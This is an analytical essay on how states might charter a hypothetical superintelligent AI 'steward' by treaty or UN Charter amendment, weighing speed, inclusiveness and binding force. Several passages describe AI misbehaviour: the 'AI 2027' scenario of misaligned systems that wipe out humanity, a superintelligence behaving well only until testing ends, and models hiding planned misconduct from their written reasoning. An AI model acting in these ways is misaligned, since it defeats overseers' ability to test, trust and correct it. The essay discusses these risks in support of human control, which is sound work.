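# Choosing the forum and legal instrument for chartering a superintelligent steward

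## What it would mean to charter a superintelligent steward

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work. None exists yet. Some writers who expect one have imagined that humanity might hand it part of the world's government by international agreement, provided that its designers had first aligned it, meaning they had made it reliably pursue the goals people intend. Here, a "steward" is a hypothetical superintelligent AI that holds lasting authority over some global affairs by agreement among states. Its charter, with a small c, is the founding text that would create it, give it powers and limit those powers. The UN Charter is the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations and binds its 193 members.

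Suppose that states give a steward three duties. It allocates compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, so a company in Texas or Shenzhen has to apply to it for capacity for a large training run. It polices the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and can order a government to open a laboratory or close one. It also settles disputes between states, such as those over the water of a shared river, and both sides have promised in advance to accept the ruling. People already do some of this work. Inspectors check chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they report to governments, which then decide what to do. The International Court of Justice decides cases between states, but only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. The steward would make the decisions itself in all three fields, with no fixed end to its term.

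A superintelligent steward would be an AI that makes decisions about people, unlike the more familiar idea of an agency through which people regulate AI. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes two candidates for such an agency. One is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. The other is a Washington-led forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed. It would set global standards and give access to the technology only to those who accept them. Most existing treaty drafts on superintelligence are also regulatory, since they would ban or restrict it, and most of their drafters would reject using their clauses to charter a steward.

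### Forum, legal vehicle and the making of a treaty

States that wanted a charter would face two separate choices. The forum is where they negotiate and adopt the text, and who takes part. The legal vehicle is the kind of instrument that contains the text, such as an amendment to the UN Charter, a new treaty or a bilateral agreement. One forum can produce different vehicles. The UN General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention, a new treaty, in 1948, and amendments to the UN Charter in 1963. States can also negotiate the same kind of vehicle in different forums. They negotiated the 1997 treaty banning landmines outside the UN, and the treaty establishing the International Criminal Court a year later at a UN conference.

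Who should negotiate the charter is already disputed. *Global, selective, or both?*, a paper from March 2026, argues that only global agreements can prevent an arms race in AI-powered weapons, because a single country that starts to build them gives all the others a reason to follow. This is a strong argument for agreeing the steward's weapons duties globally, but a weaker one for its duties over compute. Görgen points out that a handful of companies from two countries hold the computing infrastructure and frontier models, so a charter would cover most of what a steward could allocate if those two countries accepted it, and rather little if only the others did.

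A multilateral treaty usually passes through the same stages in any forum. A recent example is the High Seas Treaty, a UN agreement on marine life beyond national waters. The process starts with a mandate, a decision by a group of states to hold negotiations on a particular subject. The UN General Assembly gave this mandate in December 2017, and negotiations ran from 2018 to 2023. The treaty was adopted in June 2023. Adoption, by vote or consensus, fixes the text but doesn't yet bind anyone. Governments could sign from that September. A signature expresses support and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but a state accepts the treaty's own duties only by ratifying it, which means giving formal consent after its domestic approval procedure. The final stage is entry into force, when the treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it. An entry-into-force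 clause sets the condition, in this case sixty ratifications and a wait of 120 days. The treaty took effect in January 2026, a little over eight years after the mandate.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the background rules. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law. Unless a conference decides otherwise, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text, so a hostile minority of a third or less cannot block it. Those states can still refuse to join, and a treaty creates no duties for a non-party, a state that has not consented to it. Governments that do not want to wait for a treaty to formally enter into force can use provisional application, which means applying all or part of it before then.

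### Five legal jobs

A charter would have to do five things in law:

1. Create the body. An ordinary founding treaty sets up an organisation and lays down how its members choose the officials. A charter would also have to identify the software that counts as the steward, and settle who hosts it and who may retrain it or install a successor. A new version could behave quite differently under the old name.
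2. Confer powers. International organisations have the powers that their members give them, but the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that they also have those which their duties necessarily imply. For a human secretariat this is a convenience. A superintelligence could build a plausible legal argument for almost any implied power, so a cautious drafter would write out the limits and exclude implied powers altogether.
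3. Oblige states to obey. The power to decide does not by itself create a duty to comply. Article 25 of the UN Charter commits members to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, while most resolutions of the General Assembly only recommend. Without something like Article 25 the steward would be an adviser.
4. Settle conflicts with other treaties. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives obligations under it priority over obligations under any other agreement. If the Security Council put a state under embargo and the steward allotted that state a shipment of chips, UN members would have to follow the Council. A new treaty could not reverse that order of priority; an amendment to the UN Charter could.
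5. Provide for amendment or revocation. Where a treaty is silent about leaving, the Vienna Convention presumes that its parties may not leave, with narrow exceptions. Silence would therefore favour the steward. Even an explicit right to revoke would be worth only as much as the physical ability to switch the system off.

A superintelligent steward would be an organ without precedent in international law, which works by influencing states. The steward would not be a party to its charter, and the pressures that lead governments to keep treaties, such as fear of retaliation or of losing other states' trust, might not affect it. Whether it stayed within its powers would depend on how its makers had trained it and on what people could still do to stop it.

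### Three routes

States could amend the UN Charter. Under Article 108, two-thirds of UN members must vote for an amendment in the General Assembly, and two-thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). An amendment would bind even the members that voted against it, but any of the five permanent members could block it by refusing to ratify it.

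States could negotiate a standalone treaty at a conference, as they did for the International Criminal Court in Rome and for landmines in the Ottawa process, and open it to every state that wished to join. No government could veto the text, but the leading states, those whose companies or agencies could build or block a superintelligence, would be free to stay out.

Alternatively, the leading states, currently mainly the United States and China, could strike a bargain between themselves before offering it to others. This route starts with the two governments whose refusal would do the most damage, but other states could only accept or reject terms they had no part in writing.

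### Who has proposed anything close

No government proposes a steward. The closest thing to a proposal is a fictional scenario, "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows an AI race between the United States and China. In one of its two endings, the two countries' superintelligent systems negotiate a peace deal and jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, whose official purpose is to uphold the treaty. Both governments accept. But the systems were misaligned all along, and Consensus-1 wipes out humanity. In legal terms, this is a great-power bargain with a steward as its enforcer. The scenario isn't evidence that this would happen, but it shows how a charter could satisfy everyone who signs it and still fail completely because of a flaw in the steward rather than the text.

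Elias Carayannis and John Draper, who approach the subject from arms control, propose a Universal Global Peace Treaty that would commit states never to declare or wage war on one another, by AI-enabled means or any other, and would send complaints of breach to the United Nations. They suggest that it enter into force after forty ratifications. A companion convention would ban superintelligent weapons outright. Neither text is a charter for a steward, since neither gives an AI any power, but the treaty is relevant because Carayannis and Draper wrote it partly for a superintelligence to read. They argue that such a system might take the treaty as evidence that humanity as a whole wants peace, and might resist a government that ordered it to attack. They rely on an archival study which found that Britain and the United States joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions partly out of self-interest and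 partly to remain in good standing among other states. Extending that finding from foreign ministries to a machine is a large step that the archival evidence cannot support.

*An international project to develop AGI*, by the philosopher William MacAskill at Forethought, proposes an intergovernmental organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people). Its members would control the project by voting, so people would continue to govern the AI. The paper's rough draft treaty covers four of the five jobs but has no clause on conflicts with other treaties. The arrangement would be interim, with a definitive one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045 at the latest. A charter could include a similar deadline.

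### The argument of November 2026

Ceding decisions to superintelligent AI became a subject of public dispute in late November 2026, with no treaty in prospect. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the company's discussions, but drew on public remarks for the views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, and had suggested in a 2024 essay that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. He had also said that in many cases people would want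 to stay in charge even if they decide worse.

Mills describes how supporters of handing control to an AI argue by analogy with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Likewise, once an AI prevents disasters better than any person can, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. The argument is weaker for a steward than for a car, because road statistics come from a vast number of comparable journeys and nobody disputes what a safe journey is. A steward would govern one world, without a trial run, on matters where states disagree about which outcome would be good.

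Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that Amodei complained that the Axios story had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting.

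Amodei's distinction between completing tasks and governing applies to the steward. An AI that drafts a plan for sharing out compute, which a council of governments then debates and votes on, is completing a task. An AI that orders a laboratory to close is governing, which Amodei's statement rules out unless democratic institutions keep the last word. The first arrangement can turn into the second without anyone amending the legal text, because a council that approves every plan without reading it keeps only formal authority.

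Before Amodei's reply, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei answered that unnamed competitors were using such phrases for commercial and political positioning while building much the same products. Williams (2026) rejects Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that it is fair to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

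It is hard to tell how many people hold this view. Williams cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Some of them may accept a handover without wanting one. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an AI developer at one of the large laboratories who thought permanent rule by a benevolent machine was the likely outcome. He said it was not the outcome he preferred, but that it was much better than everyone dying.

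Governments have moved towards restraint. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, to calls by world leaders at the United Nations in September to rein in the race to superintelligence; he welcomed them and asked for practical solutions. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on a core principle, that humans always retain control over AI systems. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

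- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement describes no treaty, and the G20 normally works through political declarations, which need no ratification and are not legally binding. A steward whose authority states could not take back would violate the guardrail about stepping in, though one that people could overrule at any moment might just satisfy it. Burnham's "always" seems to leave no room to change that later.

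### The view that no charter should ever be written

Some people, including Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, would reject any charter, however well drafted. In a Harvard lecture in October 2026, Ball described a belief across the industry that machines will come to run companies and governing bodies, which people hold because it seems inevitable and not because they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He rejects both the inevitability and what he called the forfeiture of human primacy. He argues that someone who held this belief five or ten years ago, if told what today's systems can do, would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. Ball admits that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many basic tenets of liberalism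 might have to be abandoned. He later published a version of the lecture on OpenAI's website, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own opinion and not the company's. The employment figures are fair evidence about the pace of change, but they are little guide to what a superintelligence would do to institutions.

The objection from self-determination concerns who rules, so it does not depend on forecasts and would stand even if the steward governed superbly. Amodei reasoned the same way when he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a central authority may well decide faster but that this does not justify giving up self-government. Ratification only partly answers the objection, because governments that consent to a lasting authority also consent for people not yet born.

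Others object on safety grounds to building superintelligence at all. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants states to ban it now instead of waiting for another warning shot. If the ban held, there would be nothing to charter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, has seen only one alternative to letting AIs take charge that is neither worse nor too unstable to last, which is not building superintelligent AI. Anyone who opposes a charter but expects superintelligence to arrive anyway still needs to explain how people would keep control of it.

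The choice of forum and instrument matters to opponents of a charter too. An international ban on superintelligence would itself be a treaty, so its drafters would need a forum, a mandate, and ratification in Washington and Beijing, and one capable country that did not join could defeat its purpose. The choice also affects how easily opponents could stop a charter. At the UN, they would need to win over one permanent member. At a standalone conference, they could only stay out and persuade others to do the same. If two governments instead negotiated a great-power bargain, they might conclude it before most parliaments had debated it.

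Authority can also pass to machines without a charter. Görgen describes the United States as building its AI governance through executive orders and company blueprints, with no treaty and no vote. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five, ten or twenty years people will no longer understand the financial and political systems around them. When authority shifts gradually like this, there is no text for anyone to reject. A charter would at least have to be adopted and ratified, so governments and legislatures could refuse it, and the choice of route determines how many of them get that chance.

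## Three tests for a route: speed, inclusiveness and power to bind

A route to a charter can take too long, leave out people whom the steward would govern, or produce a text that the states with the computing power ignore. A route that avoids one of these failures may still have another, so each failure needs its own test.

### Speed

Speed is the time from the mandate, when a group of states decides to negotiate, to the first day the steward can issue a decision that a state has a legal duty to carry out. Three stages need separate timing: from the mandate to the adoption of a text, from adoption to entry into force, and from entry into force to a working steward. If two governments negotiate in private and never announce a mandate, the start of their talks is the nearest equivalent.

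Signing comes early in the second stage, and a signed treaty can still be years from taking effect. The General Assembly decided on 5 December 1966 to call a conference on the law of treaties, with sessions in 1968 and 1969, according to a history by the United Nations (2008). Delegates adopted the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) on 22 May 1969 with 79 votes in favour, and governments began to sign it the next day. Thirty-five states then had to ratify it, and it did not take effect until January 1980. The High Seas Treaty, by contrast, was slow to negotiate but fairly quick to ratify.

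| Treaty | Mandate to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | 2 years 5 months | 10 years 8 months | 13 years 1 month |
| High Seas Treaty | 5 years 6 months | 2 years 7 months | 8 years 1 month |

The Vienna conference went quickly partly because the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had worked on the subject since 1949 and gave the delegates a nearly complete draft. Nobody has such a draft for a steward. Having few negotiating parties doesn't guarantee a short first stage either. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would restrict superintelligence rather than empower it, points out that the START nuclear arms treaty of 1991 took nine years to negotiate, although only the United States and the Soviet Union were involved.

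No precedent shows how long the third stage would take. Most new treaty bodies need a budget, a secretariat and a first meeting. A steward would also need a host, and inspectors would have to confirm that the software on its machines was the version states had agreed to. Provisional application could let the steward start operating sooner, but the steward might then govern before many legislatures had approved it.

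Forecasts differ on how much time there is. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040.

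If states agreed on a mandate in January 2027, their charter would take effect in early 2035 at the pace of the High Seas Treaty, or in early 2040 at the pace of the Vienna Convention. The first date is well before Erdil's median and the second is close to it. On the shorter forecast, both are years too late, and by then some company or government would either control an unchartered superintelligence or have lost control of one. But a faster route isn't always better, because states that adopt a charter before the system exists cannot have tested what they are putting in charge.

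### Inclusiveness

A treaty can be inclusive in who drafts it, who votes on it and whom it binds, and these three groups can be very different. The 25 jurists then on the International Law Commission drafted the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Seventy-nine states voted for the final text, and 118 were parties by February 2026. France voted against it and has never joined.

Drafting would matter more than usual for a steward, because the drafters would choose the system, its host and its training. A government that first sees the text at the vote can do little about these choices except say yes or no. A route should therefore get a separate mark for each of the three groups. If a conference of 190 states approves a text drafted by two governments, for example, the voting is inclusive but the drafting is not.

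The number of states a charter binds is also a poor measure of how much of the world's AI it covers. In an invented example, the world has 100 units of frontier computing power and the 193 UN members fall into three groups.

| Group | States | Share of UN members | Units of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ratify | 150 | 78% | 9 |
| Two leading states | 2 | 1% | 85 |
| Other states that stay out | 41 | 21% | 6 |

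If 150 states ratified the charter without the two leading states, it would look close to universal, but its steward could allocate only 9 units of computing power, and companies in the leading states would not have to apply to it. If only the two leading states ratified, the steward would allocate 85 units on behalf of one per cent of the UN's members. The charter would cover 94 units and most governments only if both groups joined.

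Weighting states by their computing power makes sense only for the steward's duty to allocate that power. Nearly every state must join a ban on biological weapons, but the states along a river can settle a dispute over it themselves. Even for computing power, ownership complicates the count because a company from one country may run its data centre in another. The charter would have to specify which government is responsible for the data centre.

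Shares of computing power can also change quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what happens if a country outside an AI treaty suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows twelve. Finke writes about agreements to cap AI development, the reverse of empowering a steward, but the same building times apply. A charter that covers 94 per cent of the world's computing power when it takes effect could cover noticeably less a year later.

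### Power to bind

A treaty in force legally binds the states that have ratified it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, it creates no duties or rights for a non-party without that state's consent. A duty arises under Article 35 only if the parties intended it and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing. But a non-party's consent to a right is presumed under Article 36 unless it indicates otherwise.

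A charter's drafters could use this difference by letting any state, party or not, apply to the steward for chips on condition that it opens its data centres to inspection. A non-party that applied would have to meet the condition, because Article 36 obliges a state that exercises such a right to comply with the conditions attached to it. This might attract many countries that have few chips, but it would give no leverage over countries that can make or buy all the chips they want, which are the ones a charter most needs.

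A state is bound against exit if it cannot lawfully leave when the steward's decisions begin to hurt it. Article 54 lets a party withdraw in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 bars a party from leaving unless the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The departing state must then give at least twelve months' notice. For a treaty to limit AI, Finke recommends four months, to match the building times. Under a steward, the departing state would remain subject throughout the notice period to the system it was trying to escape, which would know of its plans.

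Article 62 lets a state argue that changed circumstances release it from a treaty, but the conditions are strict. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the duties that remain. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1997, when Hungary used it in a dispute with Slovakia over dams on the Danube. For a treaty to limit AI, Finke thinks that Article 62 might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties. But that change may not count as unforeseen, because governments that charter a superintelligence know that it may transform the world, and they can't later claim that they didn't foresee a change their negotiators discussed.

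If the steward turned out to be misaligned, Article 48 looks more promising. It lets a state argue that its consent was invalid because it relied on a mistaken belief about an essential fact, and the steward's alignment would surely be essential. The argument fails if the circumstances had put the state on notice of a possible error, and a government that signed after years of public warnings about misalignment would struggle to deny that it had such notice. A state that relies on either article must also notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement.

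North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, is the hard case for all such rules. The treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it states what extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that all but one day of the notice period had run in 1993. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and it has nuclear weapons whether the treaty still binds it or the withdrawal became valid once three months had passed. A lawyer can argue either position.

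Whether a treaty binds a state in practice depends on what the state would lose by breaking it. Finke assumes that the parties to an AI treaty cannot shut down each other's systems. In that case, the great powers face few material pressures to comply, and their main reason to do so is to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most while states gain from trading with each other, and Finke is unsure that states with advanced AI and states without it will continue to do so. A stronger arrangement would give each party a key to the others' AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt it by withholding the key. States could require these keys to be installed before the steward is switched on.

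States can also be bound by a rule they didn't specifically consent to. Every UN member except the five permanent members accepted on joining that the others can amend the UN Charter over its objection, so its consent is general and sometimes eighty years old. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention does not prevent a treaty rule from becoming customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty. That usually happens with general rules of conduct, such as the protection of diplomats, so a duty to obey one institution that runs one AI system is unlikely to become customary law.

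### Recognition is not obedience

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a government responsible for injuring one of its agents. Israel was not yet a member, so it mattered whether the UN could also claim against non-members. The Court answered in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the advisory opinion that also established the doctrine of implied powers.

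The UN Charter does not settle whether the UN is a legal person, so the International Court of Justice reasoned from the work that members had given the UN. They had equipped it with organs and special tasks, promised to assist it, and made treaties with it. The court thought the UN could hardly operate without rights and duties of its own. It concluded that the UN was an international person, though neither a state nor a "super-State". It also concluded that the UN could bring claims, because the UN's work would stall if fifty-eight or more foreign ministries had to act together each time.

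The judges extended this to non-members in a single sentence. They held that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, had the power to create a body with "objective international personality", meaning a legal personality that even states that have never recognised the body must accept. The International Court of Justice was unanimous that the UN could claim for damage to itself, but divided eleven to four over whether it could also claim for the harm to the victim.

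None of this gave the UN authority over non-members. The judges assumed that the state had broken a duty, and decided only whether the UN could bring the claim. National company law is similar. A French company can sue a German shopkeeper who owes it money, and he cannot reply that he never recognised the company, but he doesn't have to follow its board's decisions. Likewise, a non-party that unlawfully detained the steward's inspectors might face a claim from the organisation that runs the steward, but it could lawfully refuse the steward's order to close a laboratory.

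The judges' reasoning depends on how many states create the organisation. In the invented example, the 150 ratifying states could rely on it to give their organisation objective personality, even though they hold only 9 units of computing power. The reasoning offers little help to two leading states acting alone. They could make the steward powerful, but other governments could treat it as only a joint project of Washington and Beijing.

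### Would a self-enforcing steward make the law irrelevant?

A sceptic might say that all these distinctions are beside the point, because a steward strong enough to enforce its own charter would get its way under any legal form. The argument needs three premises:

1. A superintelligent steward could compel any state to comply.
2. It would use that power to enforce the charter.
3. If it did, the way in which states had adopted the charter would make no difference to the outcome.

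Some people who work on AI take the first premise seriously. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). But overthrowing one government is a smaller task than keeping 193 obedient for decades. More importantly, a steward might lack that power at its founding and gain it later. At first, it would run in data centres that a government could disconnect, have only the access its hosts had granted, and depend on states to carry out its orders.

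The second premise undermines the argument that relies on it. If the steward enforces the charter because its makers trained it to treat the text as binding, then the wording determines what it does, so it matters a great deal who negotiated that wording and where. If the steward instead pursues its own goals and cites the charter when convenient, it is ruling by force, and the sceptic can no longer say it is enforcing the charter.

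The third premise leaves out the period before the steward is strong, when somebody has to decide which system to switch on, who may do it and with what instructions. A charter is how states would decide this together. The route also affects who resists. A leading state that had no part in the decision might build a rival system, or attack the steward's data centres while it still could. A government could physically install its own superintelligence and ignore everyone else, whatever the law said, but that system would have no agreement behind it and would not be a steward in the sense used here.

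The sceptic is right about the later period, when a steward could overpower every state. This is a reason for states to impose the strongest controls at the start, while they still can. Examples include tests that the system must pass and keys that several governments hold.

### AI systems that follow treaties

The reply to the second premise assumes that an AI can take a legal text as an instruction, and legal scholars have begun to work out what that would involve. O'Keefe (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 3*, applies the idea to relations between leading nations. If a country's AI agents disregard the law, its promises before AGI about how it will act afterwards become harder to believe.

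*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, Institute for Law & AI, December 2025) is the most detailed proposal for treaties. It describes agents that carry out a state's instructions except where this would breach a given treaty. Before accepting a goal or acting, the agent writes out its reasoning. It looks for provisions that the plan might violate, compares plausible readings of them, and consults the rulings of any tribunal attached to the treaty. It then estimates how likely a breach is. If the risk exceeds the level the parties have agreed to tolerate, the agent refuses and may suggest another course.

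Such agents would restrain the states that deploy them, whereas a steward would give states orders. But the same technique could restrain the steward, and the charter would then be both a law for governments and part of the machine's specification. Translation would also matter, because a treaty's official versions in different languages have equal authority unless states agree otherwise. The law presumes that these versions mean the same thing, but a steward might find many places where they do not.

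The evidence that AI can read treaties well enough is encouraging but incomplete. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the 2025 Jessup competition, where law students argue an imaginary case as if before the International Court of Justice. The submissions received average to superior scores, and a few came close to full marks, although the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. In other tests, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models how to identify customary international law. The models described the correct method but did not use it, relying on sources such as reports by non-profit groups instead of evidence of what states do.

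These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors are much more capable. But the reasoning that a more capable model writes down may still not be the reasoning that produced its decision. In some experiments, models that developers had penalised for openly planning misconduct learned to leave the plan out of their written reasoning. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could set this problem aside and stress-test the agents until everyone was satisfied with their answers. That seems reasonable for an agent that manages export licences, but it is much riskier for a superintelligence, which might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

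Maas and Olasunkanmi also point out that because treaties bind states, an AI agent that is neither a party nor an organ of a party could conclude that a treaty does not apply to it. The simplest fix is for the treaty to include a clause naming the AI systems it covers. A charter would need a similar clause that also covers retrained versions and successors of the steward.

A more ambitious solution would give AI agents legal personality under international law. Maas and Olasunkanmi reject this because it would separate an agent from the state that deployed it and make it less clear who is responsible for its acts. The drafters of a charter could avoid this problem by making an organisation of states the legal person and the steward the system through which the organisation acts. They would need to spell out the organisation's responsibility for the steward, because the International Court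 of Justice did not have software in mind in 1949 when it defined an agent of the UN as any person through whom the UN acts.

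## Amending the UN Charter

An amendment to the UN Charter is the only one of the three routes that would let states impose a steward on a government that voted against it. The steward would become an organ of the United Nations, and its powers would rest on the same treaty as those of the Security Council. Article 108, a single sentence in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, sets out the ordinary amendment procedure.

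### Two-thirds, twice

Article 108 requires two-thirds of the UN's members, or 129 of 193, both to adopt an amendment and to ratify it. In the General Assembly, the two-thirds is of all members, not just those voting, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. The Vienna Convention's default rule for treaty conferences is far easier to satisfy because it counts only votes for and against. If 193 states attended a conference and 103 abstained, 60 votes to 30 would adopt the text.

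The 129 ratifications must include those of all five permanent members of the Security Council, and each state ratifies through its own constitutional process. Article 108 sets no deadline, so an amendment that is one ratification short can remain pending for decades.

Once a Charter amendment has the necessary ratifications, it binds all UN members, including those that never ratify it. Portugal and South Africa abstained when the General Assembly voted in 1963 to enlarge the Security Council, and neither is among the 107 parties listed in the UN Treaty Collection's *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*. The enlargement still applied to them, and both have since served on the larger Council.

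An amendment ratified by 129 members could place up to 64 others under a steward they had refused. Apart from the permanent five, every state counts equally regardless of population, so those 64 could include India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, and more than half of the world's people.

### Leaving over an amendment

Under the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, a member that rejected an amendment did not have to obey it but lost its membership. *Termination of Membership in the United Nations* (1960) explains that a UN member outside the permanent five, by contrast, has to accept an amendment or withdraw.

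The UN Charter has no clause on withdrawal, though delegates argued about one when they negotiated the text at San Francisco in 1945. Much of the argument was about amendments. According to the US State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945), the British wanted a sentence that would let a state leave if it could not accept an amendment, while several Americans preferred a general right to leave. Leo Pasvolsky, a State Department official who had led the planning for the UN, insisted that the United States could not join unless it could control amendments.

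The conference left withdrawal out of the Charter and instead recorded an understanding in a committee's report. A member would not have to stay if an amendment it had not agreed to changed its rights and duties and it could not accept the change. Lawyers have disagreed about how much legal force this understanding has. *Withdrawal from the United Nations: The Indonesian Intermezzo* (Schwelb, 1967) surveys their opinions, which range from treating it as part of the UN's law to Hans Kelsen's doubts that members may leave at all.

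No member has ever tested withdrawing from the UN over a Charter amendment. Indonesia, the only member to announce its withdrawal, left in January 1965 over Malaysia's election to the Security Council. When it came back in September 1966, the other members treated its membership as if it had never ended.

A government that wanted to escape a steward could therefore probably leave the UN, but it would lose its vote in the Assembly and its part in the UN's other work. Leaving might not free it completely. Pasvolsky pointed out to his colleagues that the UN, unlike the League, would be able to act towards non-members, and Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the organisation to ensure that non-members follow its principles as far as is necessary to keep the peace. A steward that polices biological weapons could rely on that provision if a state left with its laboratories uninspected. It would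 be much harder to apply the provision to the allocation of chips.

At the same meeting John Foster Dulles, later secretary of state, said that a state could always leave unless the other members were prepared to use force to keep it in. Senator Tom Connally said this had been the situation under the US Constitution, presumably with the Civil War in mind. The UN has never had its own forces capable of keeping a member in, but a steward might, so a careful drafter would write the right to leave into the amendment.

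### The amendments of 1963, 1965 and 1971

The General Assembly had 113 members by December 1963, up from 51 when the UN was founded, mostly because colonies had become independent. But the Security Council still had eleven seats. Members had been trying since 1956 to enlarge it and the Economic and Social Council, which coordinates the UN's economic work, but the Soviet Union rejected any amendment while China's seat was held by the Nationalist government, which had ruled from Taiwan since losing the mainland in 1949.

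On 17 December 1963 the Assembly adopted the enlargement anyway. Schwelb (1965), in *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, reports 97 votes for the larger Security Council and 96 for the larger Economic and Social Council, with 76 needed. France and the Soviet bloc, including Cuba, cast the eleven votes against. Britain and the United States abstained. Of the five permanent members, only Nationalist China voted for the larger Security Council.

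More than forty members ratified during 1964, none of them permanent members. The Soviet Union ratified in February 1965, Britain in June, and Nationalist China and France in August. The United States deposited its ratification on 31 August 1965, and the Secretary-General treated the amendments as in force from that day, 623 days after the vote. By then 93 states had ratified, well over the required two-thirds, and the ordinary members had been waiting for the permanent ones to ratify.

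Four governments ratified a change that they had declined to vote for. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, thinks the weight of the newly independent members probably changed their calculation. A 2015 doctoral thesis by Mahmoud Sharei, cited in the Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*, gives the more hopeful explanation that citizens and legislatures at home overruled the diplomats in New York.

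The records that Schwelb collected fit a simpler explanation, at least for France, which had something to gain. France has a veto in the Security Council but only one vote in the General Assembly, and the foreign affairs spokesman in the French National Assembly said that a stronger Council was needed to counterbalance the General Assembly's "exaggerated importance". The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, told senators that voting alignments would hardly change and that the United States would be no more likely to need its veto. The Soviet Union gave the Americans no explanation. None of this suggests that a permanent member would give way to public pressure on a matter that went against its interests.

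| Adopted | Change | In force | Days | Last ratification needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
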